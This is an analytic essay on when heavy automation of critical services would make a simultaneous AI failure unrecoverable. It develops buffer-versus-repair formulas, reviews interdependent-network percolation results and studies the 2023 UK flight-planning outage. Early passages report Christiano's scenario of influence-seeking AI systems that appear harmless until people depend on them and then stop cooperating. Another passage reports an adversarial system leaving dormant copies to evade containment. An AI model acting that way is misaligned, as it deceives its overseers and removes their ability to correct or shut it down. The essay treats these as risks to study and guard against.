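# How much automation of critical functions would make a simultaneous AI failure unrecoverable

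## The claim, and the terms needed to assess it

Power grids, waterworks, ports, banks and armies depend on software, and a growing share of that software makes decisions that people used to make. If many of these systems failed at about the same time, people would have to run the services by hand, live off stored supplies, or go without until someone repaired the systems. Some AI risk researchers suspect that beyond some level of reliance, a large enough failure would do irreversible damage.

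Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), made an influential early statement of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes what happens if alignment research fails. In that scenario, he wrote, society eventually reaches "the point where we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

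In Christiano's story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, because seeking influence gives a system reason to score well. As long as people can manage without them, such systems gain most by being useful and looking harmless. A few misbehave openly. For example, an automated company takes the money and disappears, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources. If people handle these small failures well, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would have prompted a larger and more expensive response. Meanwhile, they grow more dependent on AI systems. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack puts a few automated systems in situations unlike anything in their training. Their errors worsen the original shock, the larger shock causes more systems to malfunction, and frightened people add to the failures. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided humans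 could withstand this without a large effort beforehand to reduce their dependence, and that effort might itself be very expensive.

There are two claims here. The dependence claim is that, at some level of reliance on AI, a correlated failure from any cause would be beyond repair. The motive claim, which other researchers dispute, is that influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating once society had reached that level. The dependence claim could be right even if the motive claim is wrong, and evidence from ordinary outages can inform only the dependence claim.

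Christiano says little about dependence, however. He does not specify what share of the work machines would have to be doing, which functions they would have to perform, or how quickly people would have to recover. He mentions law enforcement, government bureaucracies and militaries as places where automation makes human control more fragile, but does not indicate how many of them it would take. A duration of "O(year)", meaning on the order of a year, appears in the comments, but it refers to the gap between AI development going wrong and a takeover by robots, not to how long people would have to rebuild. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared large-scale delegation to hiring 100 billion employees, and said people could not reverse it because they would have no other options and because the system could stop them. He did not quantify the lack of options there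 either.

### Basic terms

A *critical function* is a service whose long absence would cause many deaths or end orderly government. Tap water is a critical function, but streaming television is not, even though many people would miss it. The absence has to be long because most households can do without tap water for an afternoon.

A *correlated failure* is the failure of many systems at about the same time. It happens in two ways. In a *common-cause failure*, one fault, input or shared supplier disables several systems directly, as when a tripped breaker cuts power to the kitchen light, the oven and the router. In a *cascade*, the failure spreads from one system to the next through their dependencies, as when a lorry breaks down on the ring road, drivers divert through the town, the centre jams and the buses stop running. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*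 that the two can occur together, but that correlation alone does not show that a cascade occurred.

Cascades and common-cause failures call for different defences. Cutting a link between two systems can contain a cascade, but does nothing about a fault that both already have. Having different suppliers and designs helps more against a common cause. Christiano's story is mostly a cascade, but the way organisations buy AI suggests that common causes are at least as much of a concern. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, observes that when a whole sector builds its services on the same few models, it acquires a shared dependency that no single firm can see from its own position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that unaddressed brittleness in one domain may create or worsen weaknesses in others.

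When AI systems fail, people and stored supplies can help keep critical functions going. A *manual fallback* is a way of performing a function with people and simple tools, such as a cashier who takes cash and writes receipts when the card terminal is down. *Fallback capacity* is the fallback's output as a share of normal output. If the queue moves at a third of its usual speed, fallback capacity is one third. If the cashier can look up prices only on a till that has also failed, fallback capacity is close to zero, even if the shop has an emergency plan. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about whole societies, arguing that backups that appear separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications or infrastructure, so the number of backups is a poor measure of protection.

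The *buffer* is the time that stocks, batteries or stored data keep people supplied after a failure begins. A closed freezer, for instance, keeps food cold through a night without power. *Restoration time* runs from the failure until the function is back at the level people need. When a boiler breaks, it includes the hours before anyone notices, the wait for a plumber, the wait for the part and the repair itself. Restoration time depends partly on the *independent repair share*, the part of normal repair capacity that still works when the failed systems are unavailable.

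Financial regulators already use a version of this comparison. As Shelby explains, British firms must set an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable disruption, for each important service and show that they can stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. A firm with an accurate, fair and well-documented AI system can still fail this test if it depends on one outside supplier and has never rehearsed working without that supplier. But the rules apply to firms and their services, and a firm's plan may assume that telephones, roads and other banks still work.

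### How an AI system fails

The simplest case is that the system stops. Everyone notices, staff turn to the fallback if they have one, and repair can begin.

A system that keeps running but makes errors is in some ways worse than one that stops. Shelby calls this silent degradation and gives the example of a model that scores loan applications. When the firm moves into a new group of customers, the model still processes every application on time, but its decisions become less and less accurate. Monitors built to detect outages show a healthy service, and if the firm's tolerance counts only hours of downtime, it records no breach. Without an alert, nobody turns to the fallback, and much of the restoration time may pass before anyone starts the repair. If the system controls a stock, the buffer may also be gone by then.

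The system may also act against its operators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental from adversarial loss of control largely because they call for different responses. An accident, such as automated agents competing for resources faster than people can follow, ends when somebody breaks the connection between the agents, so automatic cut-outs like the trading halts on stock exchanges may be enough. An adversarial system adapts to the response, and might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices that start up again once people relax containment. Engineers would then have to remove the threat before they could safely restore services, and restoration time would depend partly on what the system did next.

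A correlated failure can happen without an adversary. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment, where a system's goals depart from what people intended, from "pure malfunction", where the system stops working as intended. As an example of pure malfunction, they cite older GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one rare string of characters. The fault was harmless, but nobody had predicted it, and Stix and colleagues argue that faults of this kind would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely.

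### What might not come back

A failure is *unrecoverable* if nobody can repair it before it causes permanent losses. Taken literally, this includes a two-hour hospital outage in which one patient dies, which is plainly not what Christiano had in mind. The definition therefore has to specify what can't be recovered, and there are at least three candidates: a service, a functioning society, and human control.

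A service can return after months, but any deaths caused by its absence are permanent. A functioning society is harder to restore than a single service because it includes the organisations, skills and supply chains that people would use to rebuild one. Human control can disappear while everything else still works. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find it ignored, with no visible catastrophe beforehand. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a population that stays numerous and prosperous but permanently loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Conversely, a country could lose its electricity for a month while humans still made every important decision. Evidence about one of these losses therefore transfers poorly to the others. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish between the gravest cases, noting that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation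 and that collapse does not imply extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. For 12 of these, they judged the details concrete enough to estimate the losses. They rated each of the 12 on severity, which is how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how difficult the harm is to interrupt. They use the term Deviation for small events, with losses below about $1.4 billion. Bounded loss of control, which includes 8 of the 12 scenarios, is very damaging but possible to contain. Strict loss of control, which includes the other 4, is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the main example.

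The two axes are useful, but they are not enough to answer the question about automation. Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, concerns stopping a chain of failures that is already under way. It leaves out repairing the damage afterwards, which is most of what restoration time measures. They also used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so their chart cannot distinguish a severe failure that ends quickly from a milder one that lasts longer. Their nearest equivalent to Christiano's point is a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The definition does not mention what people could still do without the system, and they write that they do not know when society would enter this state.

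The definition of loss of control that Gruetzemacher adopts from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", but people in a long crisis might not be able to tell which of the two they face. For Sienicki and Sienicki, calling a loss irreversible requires explaining what closes off every realistic route to recovery. A society's failure to recover within ten years of a disaster is not enough, because it shows only that recovery did not happen in that time. A low estimated chance of recovery is not enough either, because the society may still recover. Recovery requires only enough capacity for a viable human future, not the rebuilding of today's institutions.

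This standard is hard to meet, and perhaps nobody could meet it while survivors were still trying to restore service. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a practical alternative, which is to report that a function was not restored by a given date. For critical functions, that is often more useful anyway. A city whose taps have been dry for two weeks may eventually get its water back, but once the outage outlasts the buffer and the fallback cannot cover the need, people die even if service later returns. If the dead include too many of the people who could have made the repair, the delay can lead to the loss of a society, a step that mathematical models of recovery try to capture.

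### Why the share automated does not settle the matter

In an imaginary hill town, AI runs 90 per cent of the waterworks. Crews practise manual operation every spring and can deliver half the usual flow by hand, the reservoir holds ten days' supply, and a repair takes five days. In an imaginary harbour town, AI runs only 40 per cent of the waterworks, but that includes the pumping and chemical dosing, which nobody on the staff remembers how to do. They can deliver only a twentieth of the normal flow by hand, the tank holds half a day's supply, and a repair takes three weeks. If the AI fails in both towns on the same morning, the hill town has enough water until the repair is finished, but the harbour town, with less than half the automation, has hardly any for almost three weeks.

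The share still matters, mainly through its effect on the other quantities. A utility that automates a task will usually stop paying people to do it, which reduces fallback capacity. If it also automates the repair work, restoration time after a correlated failure may grow. The share may be a fair proxy for these effects on average, but it would give a false alarm if the hill town automated the last tenth while keeping its crews and its reservoir.

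It is also unclear what should count as automation. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Shelby, around three quarters of firms already used AI. Most of the uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous. The industry's automated share could be any of these figures, depending on the definition. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of human dependence on AI, defines its threshold by how capable the AI is, not by the share of tasks it performs. The share still affects the result. At one level of AI capability, reserving 20 per cent of tasks for people working without AI preserves 92 per cent more human capability than the model's baseline.

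Even if every critical function were automated, a simultaneous AI failure might still be recoverable. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a fully automated world in which people can neither operate nor maintain the machines, and the AI one day stops working. Survivors would have to rebuild with their own hands and minds, possibly from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner conclude only that this "may or may not be an existential threat", depending on the state of the world at the time. The unknowns include how much people could still produce by hand, how long their stocks would last, and how soon they could get something working again.

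## Models of the point past which recovery fails

The short model below includes the unknowns that Growiec and Prettner leave open. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not forecasts, but it illustrates which quantities decide the outcome and which hardly change it.

### Stocks against repair

Take one critical function, such as a country's food supply, and set its normal daily output at 1. After an AI failure, the manual fallback delivers a share m of that output. People need at least a share d to get by, and they hold a stock S, measured in days of normal output. If m is at least as large as d, there is no deadline, and the repair can take months without exhausting anything. If m is smaller than d, people take d − m from the stock every day, so the buffer is

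B = S / (d − m).

Suppose the stock is ten days of normal output (S = 10), people need 40 per cent of normal output (d = 0.4) and the fallback delivers 10 per cent (m = 0.1). The stock then shrinks each day by 0.3 of a normal day's output, so it lasts 33 days.

Let W be the restoration time at full repair capacity, with all the usual technicians, spare parts, networks and diagnostic software available, and let h be the independent repair share. If restored systems cannot help to repair the rest, because they are useless for that work or because nobody trusts them yet, the repair proceeds at the same reduced speed from start to finish:

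T = W / h.

Recovery requires T to be shorter than B, so h must exceed W/B. That threshold is 6 per cent for a repair that would normally take two days and 30 per cent for one that would normally take ten.

If restored systems can help, the work speeds up as it goes. Once engineers have done a share x of the repair, their capacity has risen from h to h + (1 − h)x, and x grows at the rate [h + (1 − h)x]/W. Adding up the time from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

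T = W · ln(1/h) / (1 − h).

With h at 5 per cent and W at two days, T is about 6 days. Without help from the restored systems, the same repair would take 40 days, a week longer than the 33-day buffer lasts. The table gives T in days for other values of h and W.

| Independent repair share (h) | W = 2, no help | W = 2, with help | W = 10, no help | W = 10, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.8 | 20 | 14 |
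| 30% | 6.7 | 3.4 | 33 | 17 |
| 10% | 20 | 5.1 | 100 | 26 |
| 5% | 40 | 6.3 | 200 | 32 |
| 1% | 200 | 9.3 | 1,000 | 47 |

Without help from restored systems, halving h doubles the restoration time, but with it, halving a small h adds only about 0.7 W, or a day and a half when W is two days. Whether engineers are willing to use restored systems can therefore matter more than how many engineers there are. They usually would be after a power cut, but after an attack or an unexplained fault they might keep every restored machine isolated until they had checked it, and the formula without help would apply.

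*The enrichment paradox* models a similar relationship for human skill. One of its parameters is the capacity to relearn that remains when people have lost nearly all of an ability. Cutting this parameter 25-fold, from 0.25 to 0.01, lengthens recovery only 2.8-fold, from 28 to 78 time units. Over the same range, the formula with help gives a 2.5-fold increase and the formula without help a 25-fold one. The paper's result is close to the formula with help, as expected, because recovered capability speeds up further recovery in its model. The paper describes dependency as practically irreversible when institutions retain very little of this capacity, and recommends keeping it above roughly 0.10 through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. But a 2.8-fold delay makes dependency irreversible only if the buffer runs out before recovery is complete.

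The share automated affects these results only through quantities such as m and h. Suppose people can do by hand exactly the work that was never automated, so that 90 per cent automation leaves a fallback of 10 per cent. With the numbers above, there is then no deadline up to 60 per cent automation. The buffer is 100 days at 70 per cent, 50 days at 80 per cent, 33 days at 90 per cent and 25 days at 100 per cent. Automating the last tenth shortens the buffer by eight days and raises the h that a two-day repair requires from 6 to 8 per cent. Now suppose that the utility keeps the same share automated but moves its fault diagnosis and crew dispatch onto the same AI platform as everything else, and h drops from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Without help from restored systems, a two-day repair then takes 100 days instead of ten, which makes a recoverable failure unrecoverable.

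Fallback capacity still matters. Raising m from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the buffer, and raising it to 0.4 removes the deadline. Repair matters more once the fallback has fallen far below what people need, because little buffer is left to lose, while restoration time can still grow without limit.

Manufacturers already compare these two times. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes three years of work with Ford that compared each supplier's time to recover with its "time to survive", the longest that production could continue without loss if that supplier stopped. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 would have caused no lost sales during their estimated recovery time, and 408 would have caused very large losses. Ford spent relatively little on parts from some of the suppliers whose failure would have caused large losses,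 so spending was a poor guide to risk. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also warned that suppliers may be too optimistic about their own recovery. A bad estimate mattered less where the survival time was long, but Ford needed a careful one where it was short, and many suppliers had survival times of less than a week.

Some of the illustration's simplifications make the required h too high, and others make it too low. It assumes that service returns all at once at the end of the repair. If output instead climbed steadily from m to d, people would draw on average half as much from the stock, which would then cover a 67-day repair, and the required values of h would fall to 3 and 15 per cent. The model also assumes that the repair starts immediately. If the systems made undetected errors for ten days while the stock drained at the same rate, only 23 days would remain, and a two-day repair would need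 an h of about 9 per cent. The model also shares the stock equally among everyone, which no country has ever done. Its largest simplification is that only one function fails, so the repair crews still have fuel, telephones and food.

### Networks that collapse suddenly

Physicists have studied functions that depend on each other using percolation theory, the mathematics of how well a network stays connected as parts of it are removed. The nodes represent things like substations or computers, and the links represent the connections between them. If nodes are removed at random until a share p is left, a large random network with an average of k links per node keeps a connected core containing a sizeable part of the network only while p is above 1/k. This is because a link leads to a node with, on average, k further links, of which pk lead to surviving nodes. When pk is below one, the paths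 soon end. A network with an average of four links per node therefore loses its core when fewer than 25 per cent of its nodes survive, and the core shrinks gradually to nothing as the surviving share falls towards that level.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks, A and B, in which each node depends on one node in the other network, as when a power station needs a computer to control it and the computer needs the station's electricity. When some nodes in A are removed at random, their partners in B fail too. The losses also break A into pieces, and only the largest piece, the core, keeps working. The nodes in the smaller pieces fail, and so do their partners in B. B then breaks up along different lines because its nodes are linked differently, which causes more failures in A. The cascade ends when the cores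 of both networks contain the same paired nodes, or when neither network has a core left.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that the core of two fully interdependent random networks vanishes when p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, falls below 2.4554/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, the threshold is about 61 per cent, so the coupled pair can lose only 39 per cent of nodes at random before it falls apart, compared with 75 per cent for a single network of this kind.

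The pair also collapses in a different way. Let P be the share of all nodes that end up in the core. For a single random network,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)),

and for the coupled pair,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

A node belongs to the core if it survives the initial loss, with probability p, and at least one of its links leads to the core. The chance that none of them does is e^(−kP). In the coupled pair, a node needs such a link in both networks, so the share of nodes in the core, P, equals p(1 − e^(−kP))². When P is small, squaring makes this expression much smaller than P, so a small core cannot sustain itself and the core collapses abruptly instead of shrinking gradually to nothing. With four links per node, the core still contains about 37 per cent of all nodes when 62 per cent survive the initial loss, but there is no core when 61 per cent survive.

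Just past the threshold, the collapse is slow at first. In their review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) describe a long plateau on which the core hardly shrinks, followed by a rapid fall. They suggest that a small intervention during the plateau could stop the cascade. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) explains that the fall is rapid because each failure leaves the remaining nodes more fragile, so later failures set off more failures than earlier ones did. The system therefore looks to operators as though it has stabilised during the period when intervention would take the least effort.

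Few real systems depend on each other completely. Many communication nodes, for instance, have batteries and can run without the grid for some hours. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only some of the nodes in each network depend on the other. The core still vanished suddenly when coupling was strong, but when it was weak the core declined gradually, even though failures still passed back and forth. Partial independence can therefore prevent a sudden collapse as well as delay one. In the simplest case, where every node in B depends on A and both networks have the same number of links per node, the collapse changes from gradual to sudden when about 21 per cent of the nodes in A depend on B.

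It also matters which nodes are independent. In a single network, a few very well-connected hubs protect against random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs become a weakness in coupled networks whose nodes are paired at random, since a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. According to Valdez and colleagues, making the best-connected nodes independent improves robustness much more than doing the same for an equal number of randomly chosen nodes. A utility that can afford trained crews at only a tenth of its sites should therefore choose those sites carefully.

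Geography can make coupled networks more fragile. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaced the random networks with square grids, in which each node links only to its neighbours but may depend on a node anywhere in the other grid. Any degree of coupling then made the collapse sudden. A single grid fell apart when fewer than 59 per cent of its nodes survived, and a fully coupled pair when fewer than 83 per cent did. However, other work that Valdez and colleagues review shows that even fully coupled grids decline gradually if every node depends on a partner no more than about eight steps away. A pumping station that depends on an AI model in a distant data centre is therefore closer to the sudden-collapse case than one that depends on a control room down the road.

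The 61 per cent figure is the share of nodes that must survive the initial loss, and the 21 per cent figure is the share that stop working when their partner does. Neither measures how many tasks AI performs, so neither is the level of automation past which recovery fails. If every substation in a fully automated grid reverted safely to local control when the AI stopped, the grid's dependence on AI, measured the second way, would be close to zero.

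### What random networks leave out

Most of the damage in these models comes from the rule that a node outside the core stops working. Power grids don't follow this rule, and operators sometimes split a grid into islands on purpose, because each island can balance its own generation and demand while the trouble stays outside. In their review, Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, therefore warn against applying the original model directly to a power grid and its control system, and say that the 2010 *Nature* version of the paper mentioned these systems only as an illustration. They present such models as a way to demonstrate possible mechanisms, and leave precise predictions about particular systems to engineers.

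In the network models, failures travel along links from node to node, but in a power grid they can jump long distances. When a transmission line fails, its current shifts to every parallel path at once, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. During the 1996 blackout in the western United States, many outages that followed closely in time were that far apart. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack found that measures based only on a grid's layout correlated just mildly with simulated blackout sizes. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) also cautions about relying on layout alone, and uses a model in which a component can work fully, run at reduced capacity or fail.

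The strongest challenge to the coupled-network result comes from Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. They simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, and a communication network through which a control centre could measure overloads and order rapid changes in supply and demand. They knocked out nodes at random and calculated how often the grid still served at least half its original demand. They repeated this for different degrees of coupling and three assumptions about how failures pass between the networks.

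In the first version, communication nodes had perfect batteries. In the second, a communication node was more likely to fail the more of its local power supply it lost. In both, more coupling made the grid more robust because the control centre could relieve overloaded lines before they failed. In the third version, generators and customers dropped off the grid as soon as their communication node failed, and more coupling made the grid more fragile, as it does in the percolation model. Korkali and colleagues consider the third version far from industry practice. In real grids, a substation that loses contact with the control centre keeps running, and local equipment that needs no communication network adjusts generation or disconnects customers when the frequency drifts.

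Automation can therefore protect a grid or endanger it, depending on what a component does when it loses its controller. The first two versions describe a grid with a local fallback, and the third describes a grid without one. Today's engineering standards favour the fallback, but an operator who found that the AI handled disturbances better than the old local equipment might eventually stop maintaining that equipment. The grid could then drift from the second version to the third even as its everyday reliability improved. It is still unclear which version AI-run infrastructure will resemble. The open questions in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security risks that advanced AI brings to critical infrastructure, include when AI amplifies a spreading failure, when it dampens one, and how fast such failures spread compared with traditional cascades.

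The basic percolation model also omits stocks, time and repair crews, which matter more for recovery than for collapse. A failed node stays failed, and the result is the same whether the cascade takes a second or a month. Even the Polish simulation covers at most 30 minutes, long enough to show how far a blackout spreads but not how long it lasts.

Common-cause failures also fit these models poorly. A faulty update to a widely used AI model determines p directly, and it disables nodes by supplier rather than at random. If one supplier's customers were scattered at random and made up 40 per cent of the nodes, a single fault would destroy the core of the coupled pair with four links per node. Real customers cluster by industry and region, so the damage could be much smaller or much greater.

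Physicists have produced the coupled-network transition in the laboratory, in layers of superconducting material, according to *Multilayer network science* (2025). The mathematics therefore describes a real physical process, but infrastructure has operators, batteries and islanding schemes that a superconductor lacks. *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks* (Danziger and Barabási, 2022) reported that cascades within power grids are well documented, but that more than a decade of research had produced no convincing evidence that they cause cascades of failures in other infrastructure. Communication networks need electricity, but their failures rarely cause power cuts.

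### Repair that depends on what has failed

Danziger and Barabási argued that infrastructures depend on each other mainly during repair. A flooded road, for example, can keep a repair crew from reaching a power outage, even though the road did not cause the outage. Their most telling example is the Italian blackout of September 2003. Overloaded transmission lines caused it, and the loss of communications then made it last longer. Researchers often cite the blackout as an example of a cascade between power and communications, but Korkali and colleagues read it the same way as Danziger and Barabási.

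To measure the effect, Danziger and Barabási built programs that continually copied the live outage maps of American electricity companies. In 2019 the programs recorded the place, start and repair time of over 5 million outages. For most companies, the number of repairs in a two-hour period rose in proportion to the number of outages 95 per cent of the time. After large storms, snowfalls and fires, repairs fell well short of that proportion.

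A shortage of crews could explain some of this. To separate its effect from that of blocked roads, the researchers looked at Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded the area around Houston in September 2019. A shortage of crews should slow repairs across a company's whole territory, while blocked roads should slow only the repairs near them. After ten hours, crews had repaired more than 95 per cent of the outages over 30 kilometres from a flooded road, but 40 per cent of those within 5 kilometres were still unrepaired. Close to the flooded roads, the number of repairs per period also fell as damage increased. If a shortage of crews were the only problem, that number should have levelled off.

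That last finding bears directly on T. If repair crews are limited, a disaster ten times as large should take about ten times as long to repair, and longer still if the damage also reduces the capacity to repair. Delays in restoring power also delay other services. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a regression analysis of recovery after hurricanes, which attributed 93 per cent of the course of recovery in telecommunications, 89 per cent in water and 77 per cent in hospitals to the return of power.

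In the equation that Danziger and Barabási use, repair in one network proceeds at the rate

r = r₀[1 − α(1 − y)],

where r₀ is the normal rate, y is the working share of the supporting network nearby, and α measures how much repair depends on that support. If the supporting network is completely down, y is zero and the rate is r₀(1 − α). So 1 − α is the independent repair share, h, under another name.

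When two networks support each other's repair, the equations can have two stable outcomes for the same rates of damage and repair. In one, both networks work almost as well as if they were independent, and recover from small shocks. In the other, both have failed completely and stay that way, because repairing either network requires the other. A large enough shock moves the system from the first to the second, and Danziger and Barabási call the result a "catch 22". This model is the closest of those here to Christiano's point of no recovery. The slowdown of repairs has been measured, but the permanent collapse is a prediction that has not yet been observed in any storm.

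The equations also show that a small amount of independent capacity would be enough for recovery. Suppose that repair at full capacity is 1,000 times as fast as new damage. With h at 5 per cent, repair is still 50 times as fast as damage even when every supporting system is down, and the failed share falls towards 2 per cent. The networks recover, though slowly. The collapse is permanent only if h is so close to zero that repair can barely keep up with ordinary wear. At values of h well above that, a society could still run out of food or clean water while its repairs were making steady progress, so the calculation needs to include the stock.

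Danziger and Barabási's comparison of their simulations with the outage data is one piece of evidence on the pessimistic side. Only full coupling (α = 1) reproduced the shape of the observed slowdown, which taken literally means h = 0. The data come from regional disasters, in which crews, vehicles and parts could still arrive from places the storm had missed, so a stalled local repair is weak evidence about a whole country's repair capacity. But after a correlated AI failure, there might be no unaffected region to send help, and the local figure would then be the relevant one.

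Even with working repair crews, a network that has collapsed may need better conditions to recover than it needed to stay up. Valdez and colleagues describe a model in which nodes fail either on their own or when too few of their neighbours are working, and recover after some time. As conditions worsen, the network stays up until it reaches a threshold, then most of its nodes go down. Returning conditions to just above that threshold does not revive it, because each repaired node is surrounded by failed ones and soon fails again. The network recovers only once conditions improve well beyond the threshold, an effect physicists call hysteresis.

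Hysteresis would make W misleading. Restoration times estimated from ordinary faults are a poor guide to restarting after a general collapse, because in an ordinary fault the rest of the network is up and supports each repair. Hysteresis may also affect the people who do the repairs. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) models how people's competence changes when they hand work over to a tool, and also finds two stable states and a threshold past which competence collapses. If repair skills behave like that, h could fall abruptly after years in which gradual increases in automation had seemed harmless.

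But the collapsed state need not be permanent. Valdez and colleagues note that chance alone can return a small network to its working state. A country cannot rely on this. They also describe a repair strategy for the coupled networks of Buldyrev and colleagues, in which crews work outwards from the surviving core. Crews can restore a failed node and its partner in the other network only if each lies next to the working part of its own network, and each attempt succeeds with a certain probability. If that probability is above a critical value, the whole system recovers. The strategy requires a surviving core, and the restored nodes must be able to support the next ones.

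## The UK air traffic control failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, the system that processes flight plans for most UK airspace stopped for almost six hours. The system was conventional software, not AI, and the failure was much smaller than the one Christiano imagined. But two investigations recorded it almost minute by minute, so it provides real values for several quantities in the model above. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, commissioned an outside panel to produce the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, carried out its own internal investigation.

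### Two computers, one fault

Airlines file a plan for every flight through controlled airspace. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds further points along the route and sends the plan to the countries concerned. At NATS, a system called FPRSA-R extracts the UK part of the route and passes it on for display to controllers.

At 08:32, FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The software matched it to the DVL in the original plan, which was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away. As a result, it placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long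 before its entry.

FPRSA-R shut itself down to keep false data from reaching a controller. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same error and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds.

The two computers were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software. This arrangement works well against hardware faults, and NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said that protecting against them was its main purpose. If a hardware fault stopped each computer on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both would be down on one day in a million. But if a flight plan that the software could not handle arrived on one day in 1,000, both would fail that day, and a third identical copy would not help. The August 2023 outage was a common-cause failure of this kind, and identical copies of an AI model could fail together in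 the same way.

NATS uses more than one kind of software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar. It told the CAA panel that the main obstacle to doing this more widely was the cost of developing, integrating and checking the extra software. A cheaper defence would have been for the system to set the faulty plan aside and keep running. NATS objected that the software could not detect whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel still thought that the design should have isolated such plans better. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should not have received a plan that had just stopped the primary system.

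An earlier version of the software would not have failed. In June 2024, NATS engineers ran the same plan through the 2018 version, and a check they had not known about sent it to staff for manual handling while the other plans went through as usual. Frequentis Comsoft had left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. None of more than 400,000 test plans had the combination of six features needed to expose the gap. The system had also processed some 15 million real plans since 2018 without a failure of this kind, so its record gave no sign that it had become more fragile in 2021.

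### A fallback meant for corrections

With both computers down, staff had to type in flight plans by hand. They could manage about 60 an hour, 7 or 8 per cent of the roughly 800 that FPRSA-R typically handles at busy times.

NATS normally uses manual entry to correct the few plans that the software rejects, and it had provided staff and equipment for that job. Its control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals. The centre at Prestwick had two more, but staff there had only learned to make minor changes to plans, not to enter full ones. According to NATS, incoming plans reached the Swanwick staff through a single printer during the failure, in a different format from usual, and staff had to translate them before typing them in. One of the checklists for this kind of failure advised staff to expect an outage of up to an hour.

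Before 2004, people did most of this work. NATS estimated that replacing 80 per cent of FPRSA-R's output manually would take about 200 extra staff, working around the clock for the seven busiest months of the year, at an annual cost of £10.75 million. It also expected more typing errors, which could endanger aircraft. The CAA panel agreed that a fallback on this scale was not justified.

The decision is fairly close on cost alone. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, which would pay for seven to nine years of the extra staffing, and this was the first such failure in five years. The extra staff would have prevented only part of the loss. The panel's conclusion therefore seems right for a six-hour failure, but it would be harder to defend if outages could last for weeks or if the same staff could cover for several systems.

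### Stored data that went out of date

NATS always holds flight data for the next four hours, so controllers still had something to work from when the processing stopped. The data soon began to go out of date because aircraft change speed, height and route, and flights leave late. Somebody had to type in each change. Some NATS staff expected to restrict traffic only near the end of the four hours, while those running the operation planned to start earlier.

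NATS told the CAA panel that manual entry could keep up with changes for only about two hours, however much data was stored. The useful buffer was therefore about half the nominal one, and storing six or eight hours of data would have made little difference. Controllers also could not make the data last longer by using less of it, because each entry described a particular flight at a particular time. The formula in the previous section would have overestimated the buffer here, because it assumes that the stock does not go out of date. Disruption also tends to produce more changes as airlines look for other routes and departure times, so keeping the data accurate takes more work during a failure.

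### Four hours to reach the manufacturer

| Time | Repair | Limit on flights |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both computers shut down | None |
| 09:06 | On-site engineers call a specialist at home | None |
| 11:00 | Specialist is driving in | 360 an hour |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives | 360 an hour |
| 12:30 | Full restarts have failed | 60 an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer | 60 an hour |
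| 13:00 | Engineers have isolated the faulty plan | 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 an hour |
| 15:24 | Repair complete | Limits begin to ease |
| 18:03 | Repair complete | None |

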